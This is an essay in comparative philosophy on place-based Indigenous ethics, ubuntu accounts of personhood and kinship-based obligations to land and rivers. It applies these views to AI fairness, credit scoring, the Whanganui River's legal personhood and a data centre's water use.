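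Bladow raises a more awkward problem with Burkhart's use of the famous speech of Chief Seattle, the nineteenth-century Duwamish and Suquamish leader. The speech survives only in an English version by a settler, Henry Smith, who may have invented much of it. Burkhart replies that many Native thinkers have said similar things. Bladow objects that if the speech is meant to reveal Seattle's own locality, it matters whether the words were his. Burkhart's theory strengthens this objection, because locality should rule out a speech that is authentic to Indigenous people in general. Bladow also thinks that pairing locality with delocality can hide exchanges between localities.

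Vanessa Watts, a Haudenosaunee and Anishinaabe scholar, uses "place-thought" for the premise that place and thought were never separate (*Indigenous place-thought & agency amongst humans and non-humans*, 2013). She describes land as "alive and thinking" (quoted in *Listening to the Land*, 2024) and holds that humans and other beings get their power to act from its thoughts. She argues that colonisers separated the question of what exists from the question of who can know it, and then attributed thought and agency only to humans. As a result, a society that had included animals and spirits, with whom people made agreements, came to include only humans.

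Watts relies on two creation accounts. In the Haudenosaunee account, Sky Woman fell from the sky world and the land began from her. The other is the Anishinaabe account of the Seven Fires of Creation. Watts insists that "these two events took place" and are not myth or legend. A blogger at Reading and Walking admits stumbling over those sentences, and many readers will too.

A sceptic can't dismiss the stories as metaphors, because "the land thinks" would then become a metaphor too, and Watts wrote the article to oppose that kind of reading. A sceptic can still accept the weaker claim that where people live shapes what they are able to think. Much of the argument about Winthrop depends only on this claim, but Watts's claim that land is itself an agent requires more, as does the Yidinji statement that Country takes notice.

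### Why a rule may not travel

Locality has a consequence for ethics, which follows in a few steps:

1. People's obligations come from the relationships that make them who they are.
2. Some of those relationships are with a particular land, its waters and its creatures.
3. What a relationship asks of someone depends on the parties and on their history together.
4. No two lands have the same creatures and the same history with the people who live there.
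5. So a rule that someone learned in one place does not automatically hold in another.

The rule might still hold in the new place, but someone has to find that out there.

A utilitarian could accept the conclusion without accepting the steps. Watering a lawn is harmless in Scotland and wasteful in Arizona, and a single principle about welfare explains both verdicts. Anyone with the rainfall figures could reach them without visiting either place. The disagreement is over step 3. On the locality view, the figures are not enough, because some duties rest on what a particular people and a particular river have already done for each other. In a passage that Waters quotes when introducing *American Indian Thought*, Deloria complains that a Western concept tends to "rough off the edges" of experiences to confirm a general proposition. An Indian statement, he says, can apply to many things while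 keeping the details that distinguish them.

Even if each place has its own right answer, a people can't call just anything right on its own land, according to Áila Kel Katajamäki O'Loughlin, the Sámi philosopher who wrote about rocks in the American Philosophical Association's 2024 issue. She holds that there are many ways to do right, depending on who you are and where, but that breaking the reciprocity between beings, for example by taking too much or by exploiting them, is the one clear wrong everywhere. She draws on Deborah McGregor's account of *mino-mnaamodzawin*, the Anishinaabe idea of living well with the world, which allows many paths.

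O'Loughlin says that to find the right path in a particular place, people should pay attention to their relations, put effort into them, stop taking part in exploitation, and do all this with others, since no one person can see everything. Her example is a neighbour whose three grandchildren stay over every other Thursday. If you know this, you can hold your noisy party on another night, but you couldn't have learned it from a general theory.

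In one respect, O'Loughlin's view is stricter than ordinary universalism. The Sámi traditionally leave gifts at *siedis*, sacred sites that are often unusual rocks, to thank the land for what it has given. O'Loughlin asks non-Sámi people not to copy this custom, whereas a universalist who admired it might recommend it to everyone. In her view, people who copied it would be attending to someone else's relations instead of their own, and appropriating those relations as well.

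O'Loughlin's argument depends heavily on her one universal wrong, exploitation. The Swedish company LKAB has mined iron under Kiruna, in Sámi territory, since 1898, and the mining has buckled the ground so badly that the town is moving. In 2023 LKAB announced a deposit of rare earth metals next to the mine. O'Loughlin objects that the company intends to go ahead whether or not it has good relations with the Sámi, whose reindeer migrate through the area. A miner could answer that Kiruna exists because of the mine, and that his family has its own century of history there. We can learn from local knowledge what the reindeer need, but when two communities on the same land disagree, the judgment rests on the general ban on exploitation. That is closer to familiar universal ethics than Burkhart's attacks on "false universals" suggest.

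### People who have moved

Place-based traditions have rules for travel. An Aboriginal visitor enters another group's Country under that group's law, and its traditional owners may hold a ceremony now known as a Welcome to Country. People who stay away from home are harder cases, because visitors return.

John Miller, the Métis philosopher who wrote about wahkohtowin in the American Philosophical Association's 2024 issue, grew up in the territory of the Ktunaxa people in British Columbia. He says that their land was intrinsic to his being in his formative years. He now lives in the territory of the Lək̓ʷəŋən (Songhees and Esquimalt) peoples, and he reports that his more pressing obligations are now there. He had no kinship with that land until he arrived. Neither territory is his own nation's homeland, so he did not simply inherit these ties.

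If Miller is right, the theory does not imply that everyone who moves leads a diminished life. But his view also raises the worry that a settler could claim the same kinship on arrival. Miller, however, says that he himself has acquired duties, and he does not mention acquiring a claim. O'Loughlin, who lives on Dakota and Anishinaabe land in Minnesota, likewise says that she looks to those peoples for leadership while drawing on her Sámi and Irish ancestors. Deloria also allowed that a group could put down roots in a new land and form relationships with the beings there, but he had a much slower process in mind.

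As far as we know from his essay, Miller chose to move, but many peoples had no choice. In the 1830s the United States forced most Cherokees out of the Southeast to what is now Oklahoma. Burkhart's nation is there, so he can hardly think that kinship with land requires staying where one's ancestors lived. He argues that colonisation is never complete, "always obscuring but never erasing", and that what remains of people's relationship with the land gives them a basis for resistance that the coloniser didn't create.

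People can also lose their relationship with a place without leaving it. Sinclair describes Koyukon elders in Alaska who reported that white-fronted geese, which they call speckled-bellies, were declining in a wildlife refuge. The elders' knowledge didn't meet the biologists' standards for counting, so the managers made no plan in response. Sinclair concludes that people can be displaced on their own land when others take over its names and management.

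Pedro Lebrón Ortiz, who writes from Puerto Rico, argues in the American Philosophical Association's *Native American and Indigenous Philosophy* (2020) that Burkhart's confidence does not hold for the descendants of enslaved Africans. Burkhart had criticised Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist and theorist of decolonisation from Martinique, for seeing no way out of the struggle between coloniser and colonised. In Burkhart's view, Fanon had overlooked the part of colonised people's being that is in their land. Lebrón Ortiz replies that Fanon overlooked nothing, because being shipped across the Atlantic had cut his ancestors' kinship with land. In the new world, someone who had been Yoruba or Asante was seen simply as "The Negro". Lebrón Ortiz calls the descendants "dis-located" subjects.

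Lebrón Ortiz thinks Afro-diasporic people can still have locality. His model is marronage, the flight of enslaved people from plantations to found free communities, which they organised from fragments of African memory and from Indigenous knowledge. He sees something similar among Puerto Rican farmers and organisers who grow and distribute food without asking the state's permission. Operating outside the state isn't enough, since European pirates did that and fitted comfortably into early capitalism. People must also relate to land without treating it as something to extract from. Lebrón Ortiz gives land a smaller role than Burkhart does. He doubts that locality is what frees Afro-diasporic people from colonial ways of thinking, but he thinks it helps to stop those ways from returning.

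Lebrón Ortiz's correction seems right to me, but it raises a problem he doesn't discuss. Maroons and farmers rebuilt their locality on land that had been someone else's. In Puerto Rico, the Spanish had devastated the Indigenous population by the early sixteenth century. He notes that maroons elsewhere often lived in solidarity with Indigenous people, which is a good answer for places where those people survived and could be consulted.

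These cases also count against taking literally the claim that relationships constitute a person, because people lost their land on the voyage and still lived to remember Africa. Losing a land is more like losing a parent. A woman whose mother dies is still her daughter, and the relationship continues to shape her life and duties. Exiles often talk about land in this way. The comparison is less helpful for their great-grandchildren, who may not know which land their family lost.

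### Software with no address

Wehrheim, summarising Burkhart and others, says that nobody can distil Indigenous knowledge into statements and then "copy and paste" it into a situation with different relationships. She was writing about Western readers of philosophy, but her point also bears on software, because a developer writes a program in one place and people use identical copies of it in thousands of others.

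Software does come from somewhere. Its developers live in particular cities, and phones contain rare earth metals like those under Kiruna. Users in other countries can't easily see this, so the developers' local habits can look like neutral defaults, much as English fences once did. Setting one rule for everyone repeats Winthrop's mistake, but to set a different rule for each place, someone has to learn what each place requires, which on O'Loughlin's account takes attention, time and company.

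Suppose someone in Minnesota asks a chatbot how to show respect for the rocks near her home, and it correctly describes how the Sámi leave gifts at a siedi. O'Loughlin would still think this was the wrong advice, because the person needed to hear about the land where she lives, and perhaps to talk to the Dakota and Anishinaabe people who know it.

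## Personhood earned in community: ubuntu

People often sum up ubuntu with a saying, in Zulu *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, or "a person is a person through other persons". Ubuntu is also the quality of someone who lives up to this saying. Land matters much less in ubuntu than it does for Burkhart or Graham. Relocated villagers could still become persons through one another, though many would grieve for their ancestors' graves.

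In *Social Persons, Social Inequality and Social Death* (2020), the philosopher Anthony Oyowe explains the saying with a story from the South African writer Zakes Mda. A ragged old woman asked Mda to make her into a person, meaning that he should buy her a quart of beer. He pretended not to understand and asked whether she wasn't a person already. She told him not to be silly, because she could hardly be a person when he had not made her one. Mda's grandmother had taught him that we are animals at birth and become people when others are generous to us. She also used to shout "You are not a person!" at a selfish child, so Mda's own personhood was in question as well as the old woman's.

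Writers disagree about whether to call ubuntu Indigenous philosophy. In a chapter of Okyere-Manu's collection *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021), Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, attributes it to "indigenous black peoples", meaning peoples whose ways of thinking are native to the region. In the early 2000s a working group of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights accepted that all Africans are indigenous to Africa in that sense, but reserved the word for marginalised peoples. The narrower use matters in practice because a San community may need the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples to defend itself against a government elected by its more numerous neighbours.

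The word "ubuntu" causes a similar problem. It comes from the Nguni languages, which include Zulu and Xhosa, and *African communalism, persons, and the case of non-human animals* describes it as close to African communalism but not identical to it. The philosophers whom writers on technology most often cite for ubuntu include Ifeanyi Menkiti, an Igbo from Nigeria, and Kwame Gyekye, an Akan from Ghana, neither of whom was describing southern Africa in particular.

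### Menkiti: a person by degrees

Menkiti's 1984 essay starts from a sentence by the Kenyan theologian John Mbiti: "I am because we are, and since we are, therefore I am." Burkhart's formula for Native philosophy is almost the same. Menkiti takes Mbiti's sentence to mean that the community comes before its members and that the community, rather than reason, will or memory, determines who is a person. In his view, personhood comes in degrees, and people can fail at it.

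Oyowe finds three stages in becoming a person. The community first incorporates a newcomer through rituals and by teaching her the rules. She then has to participate by carrying out the obligations of her position. Finally, others have to recognise from what she has done that she is a person. Menkiti calls people who live in a community without being part of it "danglers". The process takes decades because it is mostly a moral one. Menkiti points out that we can easily imagine an eighteen-year-old mathematical giant, but hardly a moral giant of that age.

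Menkiti's interpreters disagree about how literally to take his claim that personhood is earned. On Oyowe's reading, a human being and a person are two different things because they begin and end at different times. A child exists before the person does, and a dead ancestor can remain a person for as long as the living keep up their dealings with him. *Ancestral Existence and the Mind's Afterlife* reads Menkiti as describing only one thing, a human being who gradually becomes a person. The second reading is more plausible, and it is enough for a theory of earned personhood.

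### Gyekye: worth from the start

Gyekye (2002), in *Person and community in African thought*, agrees that people are communal by nature, citing an Akan maxim that a person, unlike a palm tree, is not complete in himself. But he argues that relationships only partly constitute a person. Human beings are also by nature rational and capable of virtue and choice, and the community "discovers and nurtures" these capacities without creating them. He holds that people can fail to achieve social status, but not personhood.

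Gyekye also challenges Menkiti's evidence. Menkiti had noted that English speakers call a baby "it", but English usage is weak evidence for a claim about Africa. Akan uses a single pronoun for men, women, babies and dogs, so by Menkiti's reasoning no Akan elder would be a person either. Menkiti had also noted that African communities mourn a child with much less ceremony than an old person. Gyekye answers that the Akan have other reasons for this, such as the belief, held by some, that too much grief will drive the child too far away to be reborn.

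The Akan say of a cruel or selfish man that he is not a person. Gyekye takes this as a moral rebuke, and it makes sense only if the man could have behaved better.

Kwasi Wiredu, another Akan philosopher, takes a position between the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Akan Philosophy of the Person*, he thinks that personhood comes by degrees, and he cites Kenneth Kaunda, the president of Zambia, who praised Margaret Thatcher as "truly a person". An Akan adult earns personhood by marrying and having children, supporting a wide circle of relatives, and turning up for funerals and communal work. There is no limit to how much personhood someone can earn, but every human being, including a baby or an idle adult, has an *okra*, a soul that comes from God, which guarantees a basic dignity and some unconditional rights.

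Gyekye also bases rights partly on religion, through the maxim that all persons are children of God and no one is a child of the earth. The maxim is about equal worth, but it would sound strange to Patty Krawec, who counts the land as her ancestor. The rights Gyekye defends are weaker than those in most human rights treaties, because duties come first and the community may occasionally override a right to protect itself. In his view, the duty to help others does not depend on their rights. Someone who helps a stranger in distress is responding to the stranger's trouble, and Gyekye thinks much of what others call charity is duty.

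### Metz: the capacity for relationship

Metz (2011), in *An African Theory of Moral Status*, asks who has moral standing and how much. In his view, standing depends on the capacity to take part in a communal relationship with ordinary human beings. He rejects the idea that it depends on relationships one actually has, because a hermit or a prisoner in solitary confinement would then have no standing.

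That relationship combines identity and solidarity. People share an identity when they think of themselves as "we" and coordinate their behaviour to reach shared ends. They show solidarity when they help each other for the other's sake and feel glad or sorry about how the other's life goes. Metz says English speakers would call the combination friendship, or love in a broad sense.

A being that can both give and receive this has full standing, and one that can only receive it has partial standing, so a driver who must hit either a mouse or a man should hit the mouse. Temporary or accidental obstacles, such as sleep, illness or other people's disgust, do not reduce a being's standing. A rock has no standing, because nothing can go well or badly for it. The Ojibwe man who told Hallowell that some stones are alive might have disagreed that this is true of every rock.

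Metz calls the theory African because its ideas are more prominent in sub-Saharan thought than elsewhere, just as baseball is American even though the Japanese also play it. He doesn't claim that most Africans believe it.

### From rationality to relationality

Sabelo Mhlambi, a computer scientist, brought ubuntu into the governance of artificial intelligence with a 2020 paper, *From Rationality to Relationality*. Mhlambi writes in its opening, reproduced by The Living Library, that the development of AI has depended on a Western view of personhood as rationality. Mhlambi argues that this view always excluded people, because those who defined reason denied it to women and to colonised and enslaved people, and built economies and institutions accordingly. Those societies then produced the data from which machines learn. Because the machines look rational, their users overlook the discrimination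 the machines copy.

According to Wright's *Research summary* (2020), Mhlambi sees a person as someone who cultivates relationships with others. On this view, the harms of automated decisions are violations of relational personhood itself, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020). In an interview that the Center quotes, Mhlambi accepts that building AI by seeking fairness and consensus "is always going to be slow".

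The historical part of this argument is stronger than the philosophical part. Lending records could be just as discriminatory in a country where Descartes had no influence. If the objection to rationality is that it let some people decide who fully counted, the same objection applies to a community that decides who is a person.

Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, also starts from the criticism of Descartes and cited the Zulu saying against him in a 2017 essay. *Automating Ambiguity* (Birhane, 2021) also draws on Black feminist thought and on cognitive science that studies minds as embodied and active in a world. She argues that people are ambiguous and unfinished, so a machine that predicts what people will do partly fixes what they can do. The harms fall mostly on people at the margins of society, while large companies and elite universities receive most of the benefit.

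In her relational ethics, Birhane therefore judges a system from the position of those it harms most, and asks why a pattern exists before using it for prediction. She also denies that bias is a departure from a correct description of society, since a dataset can be biased because it accurately describes an unjust one. In the same thesis she reports auditing large image collections that researchers used to train their models. The audit led to the withdrawal of one collection, Tiny Images.

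She claims that precise prediction of complex behaviour is impossible in principle. Even if she is right, this is a weak objection to a bank's use of prediction, because the bank needs only to be right on average. The moral argument is stronger, because average accuracy doesn't help someone whom the bank wrongly refuses.

### What each would change in a credit score

Suppose a lender uses a model to score applicants by how likely they are to default. The model was trained on past loans, so it has little data on a woman who has always saved through a rotating credit group, whose members pay into a pot and take turns collecting it.

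Wiredu counts taking part in such groups among the activities through which an Akan adult earns personhood. Members meet face to face, and everyone notices who is missing. For Menkiti too, the woman's record there, and at funerals and communal work, would be good evidence of her reliability, and those who know her would be the right people to judge it. Judging her this way might get her the loan, but it might also bring her neighbours' opinion of her marriage into the decision. Like earned personhood, a credit score already grades people by how well they meet their obligations, and a company that wanted to score its customers' whole lives could quote Menkiti in its defence.

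Gyekye would insist that a borrower's bad credit score concerns her status, not her worth, so she keeps a right to dignified treatment and can question the standard as well as the result. But he might let lenders share her repayment record over her objection if the common good required it.

A lender on Metz's model would care partly about how an applicant's life goes, and would refuse to sell her a profitable loan that was likely to ruin her. In his chapter on AI, Metz argues against programming machines to maximise total welfare, which could, for example, mean letting a self-driving car kill one pedestrian to get two injured passengers to hospital. By the same reasoning, a lender shouldn't sacrifice some applicants to raise the total. Metz also thinks that long relationships create special duties, so an old customer would be due more patience in a bad year. However, he defends this under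 the heading "family first", and a loan officer who put his own family first would be corrupt.

Mhlambi would change who designs a credit score, and would involve the people it will be used on before anyone builds it. Birhane would start with the people who are refused loans. If they have no credit history because banks stayed out of their neighbourhood, using the model means they are refused again because they were excluded before. Equalising error rates between groups would not fix this, and the right decision might be not to use the model at all. But someone has to decide who gets a loan, and loan officers have prejudices too. People who default and lose their homes are also badly affected, and they might have been better off if they had been refused.

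Much of this advice doesn't depend on ubuntu. Consumer advocates anywhere might ask for a right to challenge a score. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) finds that ubuntu challenges the usual model of privacy and consent, since data about one person affects others, but that other relational frameworks do so too. The more distinctive suggestions, which are also the riskiest, are that a community's own knowledge of someone should count and that a lender should have a real relationship with the people it lends to.

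### Who can withhold personhood

If the community confers personhood, it can also refuse it, and some people are clearly at risk of being refused. Menkiti denies that children are persons yet, and Oyowe says Menkiti might as well have added people with senile dementia. A dissenter who rejects an obligation on principle looks to others like someone who is shirking it. An outsider has no position in the community, and so no obligations through which to earn personhood. In May 2008 mobs in South Africa killed more than sixty people, most of them foreign migrants. The killings do not refute ubuntu, since people betray every ethic, but the Zulu saying leaves open which persons are included.

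Women face a subtler problem. Menkiti says that people become persons by meeting the obligations "defined by one's stations". If a community gives wives a subordinate station, a wife becomes a person by deferring and loses her standing by objecting. Wiredu says that spouses should run the household as equal partners. But he also makes marriage and children a condition of personhood, so a woman or man who wants neither, or cannot have children, falls short however they live.

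Wiredu replies that personhood in this sense is an honour, and that losing it does not affect a person's basic dignity. This answers the worry that a community might treat a child or a failure as nothing. However, the reply works because that dignity comes from the okra, which each human being has individually and does not receive from the community, so relationships explain the honour but not the protection.

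Gyekye's reply does more for dissenters. He says people can step back from their community's values and may end up rejecting them altogether. On Wiredu's view, a reformer can become an honoured ancestor, but apparently only if she persuades the others, which does little for a reformer who is right but dies before they agree. Gyekye doesn't make her worth depend on their agreement. The weakness of his view is that he lets the community override rights to protect itself, which is the reason communities usually give for silencing someone. He also protects babies because they will grow into moral agents, which gives no protection to a child whose disability means that she never will.

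Metz's account protects outcasts best, because it bases standing on the capacity to relate to others, which nobody can take away by refusing to relate. A migrant whose neighbours hate her has the same standing as they do. But Metz admits that people with severe mental incapacities would have less dignity than others, though more standing than animals. He argues that we can relate to them more fully than to animals because we do much more for them. Yet many people do more for their dogs than for the disabled residents of the nearest institution. Metz could reply that such neglect reflects habit and not nature, but then what people actually do is poor evidence for or against his claim. Flikschuh (2025), in *How not to ground an African moral theory*, argues that Metz rejects metaphysical grounds for morality and then supplies some of his own. Oyowe compares his attempt to derive human rights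 from the value of community to eating one's cake and having it.

Oyowe himself turns the objection into a point in favor of the relational view. The sociologist Orlando Patterson described slavery as social death, because it cut people off from their kin and brought them into the master's society as nonbeings. Oyowe argues that if persons are partly made by others, then others can unmake them, which explains why slavery and apartheid do something worse than show disrespect. The old woman in Mda's story said that poverty had stripped people like her of all personhood.

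This is a good account of the harm. It also explains why a refused loan can matter so much, because someone without money cannot meet the obligations that would earn her respect. But it cannot show that the exclusion was wrong if the excluding community is the only judge of who counts. Enslaved people did recognise one another, since Oyowe notes that they often formed new connections, so there was always more than one community that could judge. To say that the enslaved were right and their masters wrong, we still need a standard independent of both groups.

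The objection succeeds against Menkiti if personhood is the only thing that protects anyone. Wiredu, Gyekye and Metz avoid it, but only by grounding basic protection in a soul, a rational nature or a capacity.

The kinship-based accounts are open to the same worry, though to different degrees. In Deloria's account of banishment and Cordova's of newborns, the group decides who counts as human. But where kinship comes from birth or land, the group has less power, because it cannot change who someone's relatives are or where they grew up.

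Communities can still change how much kinship matters. In 2007 Cherokee Nation voters amended their constitution to end citizenship for most of the Freedmen, the descendants of people Cherokees had enslaved. A US federal court upheld the Freedmen's right to citizenship in 2017, relying on an 1866 treaty, and in 2021 the Cherokee Nation's own Supreme Court struck the words "by blood" from the constitution. Citizenship is not the same as personhood, and many Cherokees opposed the amendment. But many of the Freedmen's families had lived among Cherokees since before the removal to Oklahoma, and that history did not secure their citizenship without a treaty and two court rulings.

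## How kinship produces obligations

Someone could agree that a river helped make her who she is and still deny that she owes it anything. Burkhart and O'Loughlin mostly assume that relationships create obligations. John Miller, the Métis philosopher who says he has duties to the Lək̓ʷəŋən land he moved to, argues for this in the American Philosophical Association's 2024 issue. He starts from wahkohtowin and presents his argument as one Métis person's interpretation, which other Métis communities may not share.

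### What relatives owe one another

Miller describes a duty between relatives as a directed obligation, meaning that one party owes it to another in particular. He keeps his marriage vows, for example, because he owes this to his spouse. By contrast, "reduce suffering" gives everybody the same reason to improve the state of the world, and someone who ignores it has not necessarily let down anyone in particular. Kinship is always with someone in particular, so Miller thinks a kinship duty must be owed to someone in particular too.

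The duty is also direct, because each relative owes it to the other without a third party in between. If I hurt my sister, I may upset our parents, but she is the one I have wronged. Miller admits that Métis writers on wahkohtowin don't state either feature, but he thinks both are obvious from what kinship is.

If a company that pollutes a river has duties only to the people downstream, it can settle the matter by compensating them. If it also has a duty to the river, it must still put things right with the river after paying them.

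### Darwall: who could complain?

Miller finds a similar view of duty in the work of Stephen Darwall, an American philosopher who thinks morality is mainly about the claims people can make on one another. According to Miller, Darwall holds that x has an obligation to y if and only if y has the standing to hold x accountable. Miller takes this to require that y have both the right and the ability to hold x accountable.

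The analysis explains consent well. A surgeon who cuts me open with my agreement does not wrong me, even if the operation fails, because I have chosen not to hold her to account for the cut. A burglar who cut me open would wrong me even if the cut happened to improve my health.

But Darwall requires the parties to these relationships to be rational agents who can imagine another's point of view, judge what they ought to do, and govern their conduct by those judgments. A river can do none of this. Miller considers several looser readings of the analysis to see whether any of them would include the river.

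On the most literal reading, y has to tell x that she holds him accountable. That is too strict even for humans, because it would be wrong to block a stranger's path whether or not she objected. So Miller requires only that x can reasonably expect y to hold him accountable. This explains why I shouldn't give false directions to a stranger I will never see again. For animals, he looks to emotions such as resentment, which can express a complaint without words. Orcas and crows may well resent what we do to them. But Miller finds it "almost incoherent to say that a river is indignant". If a river were indignant in some way of its own, we would hardly notice, so it could not hold us to account through its indignation.

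If Darwall is right, then, we have no obligations to rivers. Miller concludes that the analysis is inadequate. He openly presupposes that human beings have obligations to nonhuman beings and to the land, which he calls "eminently plausible", and shows that Darwall cannot account for them. He doesn't claim to have found a fallacy in Darwall, who could just as well keep his analysis and give up the obligations. Darwall could add that people owe it to one another not to ruin rivers, which would forbid much of the same conduct.

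The best-known argument for Miller's premise comes from outside Indigenous philosophy. In 1973 Richard Sylvan, then writing as Richard Routley, imagined the last human being alive destroying every plant and animal around him before he dies. Most people think he acts wrongly, which is good evidence that an act can be wrong even when nobody is left to hold the agent accountable. It doesn't show that he wrongs the trees, because he might only be violating a duty not to make the world worse, which is undirected, like the duty to reduce suffering.

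### Scanlon: a human trustee

T. M. Scanlon, another American philosopher, offers a way to include beings that cannot speak in moral reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any principles that no one could reasonably reject. A river can't reject a principle, but we can ask which principles a human trustee could reasonably reject on its behalf.

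Miller objects that the duty would then depend on a human being. If there were no other humans, there would be no trustees, and so, on this model, no duties to anything nonhuman. He does not object to people speaking up for animals, or to elders reminding children what they owe to the land, but he denies that the duty exists because of them.

Elmore (2021), in *A Critique of Scanlon on the Scope of Morality*, shows that Scanlon's theory gives rivers even less moral protection than Miller's discussion suggests. Scanlon says his theory could include trustees for animals, but he does not adopt them. He thinks an animal's pain is bad and gives us a reason not to cause it, but that we do not wrong the animal by causing it. His trustees could object only to pain, so a trustee for a river, which feels none, would have no grounds to object.

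However, Miller's own objection is weaker than it looks, because the trustee does not have to exist. Elmore takes up Matthew Talbert's point that Scanlon treats even ordinary adults as if they were their own trustees. The test is what they could reasonably reject if they thought carefully, whatever they actually say. The last person on earth could still ask what a trustee for the river would reject.

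She would not owe her duty to the trustee either. On a trustee model, we owe our duties to the animal, and the trustee works out what they are. The complaint that a duty has the wrong recipient fits Immanuel Kant's view better. As Korsgaard explains in *Reply to MacLean, Schapiro, and Wallace*, Kant thought that we have duties to be kind to animals but owe those duties to ourselves.

The rest of Miller's objection concerns the source of the duty. On the trustee model, I have a duty to the river because a reasonable human being could reject my treatment of it, whereas on wahkohtowin I have that duty because the river and I are related. A reasonable human being may help me see what the duty requires.

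### A river with two spokespeople

The New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* made the Whanganui River a legal person, called Te Awa Tupua, with human representatives. Kelly (2020) describes this as the first time a river received legal personhood, though Colombia's Constitutional Court had recognised the Atrato River as a holder of rights in November 2016. The Act also settled the historical claims of the Whanganui iwi, or tribes, over the river. According to Environment Guide's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act*, the settlement was $80 million, with a further $30 million fund for the river's health.

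Two people hold the office of Te Pou Tupua, which acts in the river's name. The iwi with interests in the river nominate one, and a government minister nominates the other on behalf of the Crown. Gerrard Albert, who negotiated for the Whanganui iwi, told the Whanganui Chronicle that "Someone's actually got to speak for this legal person." He told the NZ Herald that the office's first tests were the removal of power lines across the river and a change to the plans for a cycle bridge. Dame Tariana Turia and Turama Hawira held the office at the time.

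The role of Te Pou Tupua, the river's two spokespeople, resembles that of Scanlon's trustee, made official. But Parliament also listed in the Act the values that represent the river's essence, including a saying of the Whanganui people, "I am the River and the River is me". Parliament explains this as an "inalienable connection with, and responsibility to" the river on the part of its iwi and hapū (subtribes). They owe this responsibility directly to the river, so they would still have it if both spokespeople resigned.

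Similarly, if someone owes a child money, the child's guardian may have to sue for it, but the debtor still owes the child. So Miller is right that representatives are useful without being the source of the duty, but wrong if he thinks that human representation always makes a duty indirect. The Act also requires the spokespeople to act in the river's interests. They can therefore get those interests wrong, which would be impossible if the river's interests were whatever they declared.

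The main difficulty with trustees is that the Crown, whose conduct led to the claims, nominates one of the two. Parliament could also abolish the office, but the Whanganui people's connection to the river is much older than the Act and doesn't depend on it.

The river's legal personhood has practical effects. The New Zealand Parliament transferred the Crown's parts of the riverbed to the river, so the *Ngā Hapū o Te Iwi o Whanganui Claims Settlement Bill* has a clause for land that may include some of the bed. Officials making decisions that affect the river under certain other laws must recognise its status and explain how they did so, although they keep their discretion. The Act that made the river a legal person doesn't change anyone's rights to water, however, so a hydroelectric scheme that has diverted water from the headwaters since the 1970s could continue to do so.

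### Miller's tests for kin

Miller explains why a river counts as a relative using the American anthropologist Marshall Sahlins's definition of kinship as "mutuality of being". In this sense, relatives are "intrinsic to one another's existence", whether or not they share ancestors. Miller says that this isn't a Métis formulation. He uses it to explain the view of Métis writers that land, creatures and people are relatives, as they don't say exactly what makes them so. The elder Maria Campbell, for example, writes that wahkohtowin once meant "the whole of creation".

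Miller offers two tests, either of which is enough to make another being intrinsic to my existence. I may depend on it for my existence, or it may be impossible to understand me fully without mentioning it. A spouse typically passes the second. A biological parent passes the first at the start of a life, but Miller says that biological parents may or may not still be kin later on. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

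1. My kin are the beings that are intrinsic to my existence.
2. A being is intrinsic to my existence if I depend on it to exist, or if nobody can fully understand me without reference to it.
3. Land, water and other creatures pass both tests.
4. Kin have direct and directed obligations to one another.
5. So I have direct and directed obligations to land, water and other creatures.

To explain what these obligations require, Miller draws on Brenda Macdougall, a Métis historian of nineteenth-century Saskatchewan, who found four main values in wahkohtowin: reciprocity, mutual support, decency and order. Miller develops an ethical theory from these values, which Macdougall had used to describe a society.

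Suppose a woman looks after her father, who has dementia. Under mutual support, what she should do depends on what each of them needs and can do, so she cooks and he doesn't. Under reciprocity, this can still be a good relationship even though he gives her nothing material in return, since relatives don't have to exchange like for like. Thinking about reciprocity would also help her notice if the relationship were failing, perhaps because her brothers left all the work to her. Decency rules out some actions, such as locking him in alone all day. Order is the ideal of a relationship that works smoothly, and Miller uses it to judge what decency requires in a particular case.

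### O'Loughlin's relation-measure

Áila Kel Katajamäki O'Loughlin, writing in the same American Philosophical Association issue, reaches a similar conclusion in fewer steps. Under what she calls the relation-measure, anything that is related to any other thing has moral standing. She means this to include rocks, though philosophers at conferences have asked her more than a dozen times whether she really does. Miller has to show that a river is kin to him, but O'Loughlin only has to show that it is related to something, so even a pebble on a beach that nobody has ever visited would have standing.

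O'Loughlin holds that the one universal wrong is breaking reciprocity, which can happen between a person and a rock, or between the rock and some other being. Someone with no ties to a river or its eels can therefore still wrong the river by cutting it off from them. For the same reason, she thinks living well includes solidarity with the Indigenous people who defend rivers elsewhere.

O'Loughlin also holds that rocks have duties to us. Many philosophers distinguish moral agents, who have duties, from moral patients, such as babies, who are owed duties but have none. She rejects the distinction because it denies agency to any being that people judge irrational. She prefers what she calls two tiers of humility. She thinks she can tell what other adults ought to do (though she adds that she is probably wrong), but not what a rock, a river or a baby ought to do. This shows only that she doesn't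 know their duties, not that they have none.

Wehrheim (2024), in *Non-anthropocentrism as Participation alongside Perspective*, gives a related reason for humility, taken from the primatologist Frans de Waal. Wasps can recognise faces, but by a different physiological process from humans, so a creature may be able to do something without our mechanism for doing it. But this example helps the sceptic as much as it helps O'Loughlin, because researchers discovered the wasps' ability by testing them, and we can't easily imagine a test that a rock would pass.

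O'Loughlin also thinks we can know that rocks have already done their duty. Rauna Kuokkanen, a Sámi scholar, interprets gifts to the land as thanks for its abundance, and O'Loughlin infers that the land must already have sustained anyone who is alive to thank it. But on this view it is hard to see how a rock could fail in its duty. A rockfall that kills a climber follows the same natural laws as the cliff that sheltered him. O'Loughlin accepts that we cannot know how a rock might act wrongly, but if we could never see a rock breach its duty, it is hard to distinguish that duty from a description of how the rock behaves.

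She doesn't need this part of the theory to defend people's duties. We can be grateful to someone who helped us without being obliged to, and we are often more grateful then.

### Two percent of a river

Suppose that a company plans a data centre beside a river that carries 5,000 litres a second in the dry season, and that it has the legal right to take 2 percent of that flow for cooling. The centre would take 100 litres a second, or about 8.6 million litres a day, much of which would evaporate. In a drought that halved the flow, the same 100 litres a second would be 4 percent of it.

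On Darwall's analysis, the farmers, anglers and townspeople downstream could hold the company accountable, and it would owe them an explanation. But they can waive their complaints, as a patient does before surgery. If the company compensated them all and they all agreed to let it take the water, it would have no remaining obligation to the river, however low the water fell.

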